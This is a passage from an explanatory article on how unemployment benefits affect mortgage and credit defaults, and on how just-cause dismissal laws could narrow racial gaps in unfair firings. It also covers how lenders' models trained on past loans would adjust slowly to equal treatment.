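Employers pay for regular benefits through payroll taxes, and federal taxpayers paid for most of the emergency extensions. In the working paper, Hsu and colleagues put the cost of the extensions at $250 billion between 2008 and 2012, or about $180,000 for each of the 1.4 million foreclosures they then thought the money had prevented. They estimated the social cost of a foreclosure at only about $50,000, so preventing foreclosures could not justify the spending by itself. The spending was mainly meant to support people without work.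 They estimated that it also saved government-backed mortgage companies about $46 billion in losses.

Lenders seem to respond when benefits make borrowers safer. According to the working paper, an extra $3,600 in maximum benefits was associated with credit card limits about $3,680 higher for households earning under $35,000. These results also come from comparing states over time, so Kessler's objection may apply.

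Some unfairly fired workers would get no unemployment benefits. States generally refuse benefits to people fired for misconduct, so an employer that invents a reason for a firing may also deprive the worker of benefits. Flamang and Kancherla cite older research in which only 30% to 50% of eligible workers claimed benefits in normal times. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that more generous benefits could also lead people to save less, borrow more or search for work less urgently, but in their data the overall effect was still fewer missed payments.

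### Changing who gets fired

If employers fired Black workers without cause only as often as they do white workers, both groups in the example would default at 6.5% and the gap would disappear. A *just-cause law*, which requires employers to have a legitimate reason for a dismissal, would forbid the 80 unfair firings of Black workers and also the 20 of white workers. If every employer obeyed, both groups would default at 6.0%. If the law prevented only half of the unfair firings in each group, the gap would be 0.75 percentage points.

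Montana's just-cause law protects workers only after a probationary period. Cavounidis and colleagues found that Black workers' extra risk of losing a job was clearest between six and eighteen months after they started, so a one-year probationary period would leave them unprotected for the first half of that time.

Employers could also call a firing a layoff, as some seem to have done after the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A just-cause law would do little about unequal monitoring either, because an employer that checks only its Black workers' work can show good cause for every one it fires. To fix that, the employer would have to check everyone's work equally often.

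Most of the direct burden of a just-cause law would fall on employers, who would have to document poor performance and would sometimes keep workers they wanted to dismiss. The law could also hurt job applicants. An employer that finds it harder to fire people has a reason to hire more carefully, and if it distrusts Black applicants, it may hire fewer of them.

The law could also help developers of hiring models separate dismissals with cause from those without in their training data. Employers that must justify each dismissal have to record a reason, and an outside reviewer can check at least some of those reasons.

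Lenders' models would adjust more slowly. Suppose employers start treating everyone equally today, and a lender trains its model on the past five years of loans. Eastside's actual default rate falls from 7.7% to 6.5% at once, but the model's training data still includes the old loans. Its prediction for Eastside would take three years to fall below the 7% cut-off, and would do so only if the lender kept lending there. In the earlier example, it did not.
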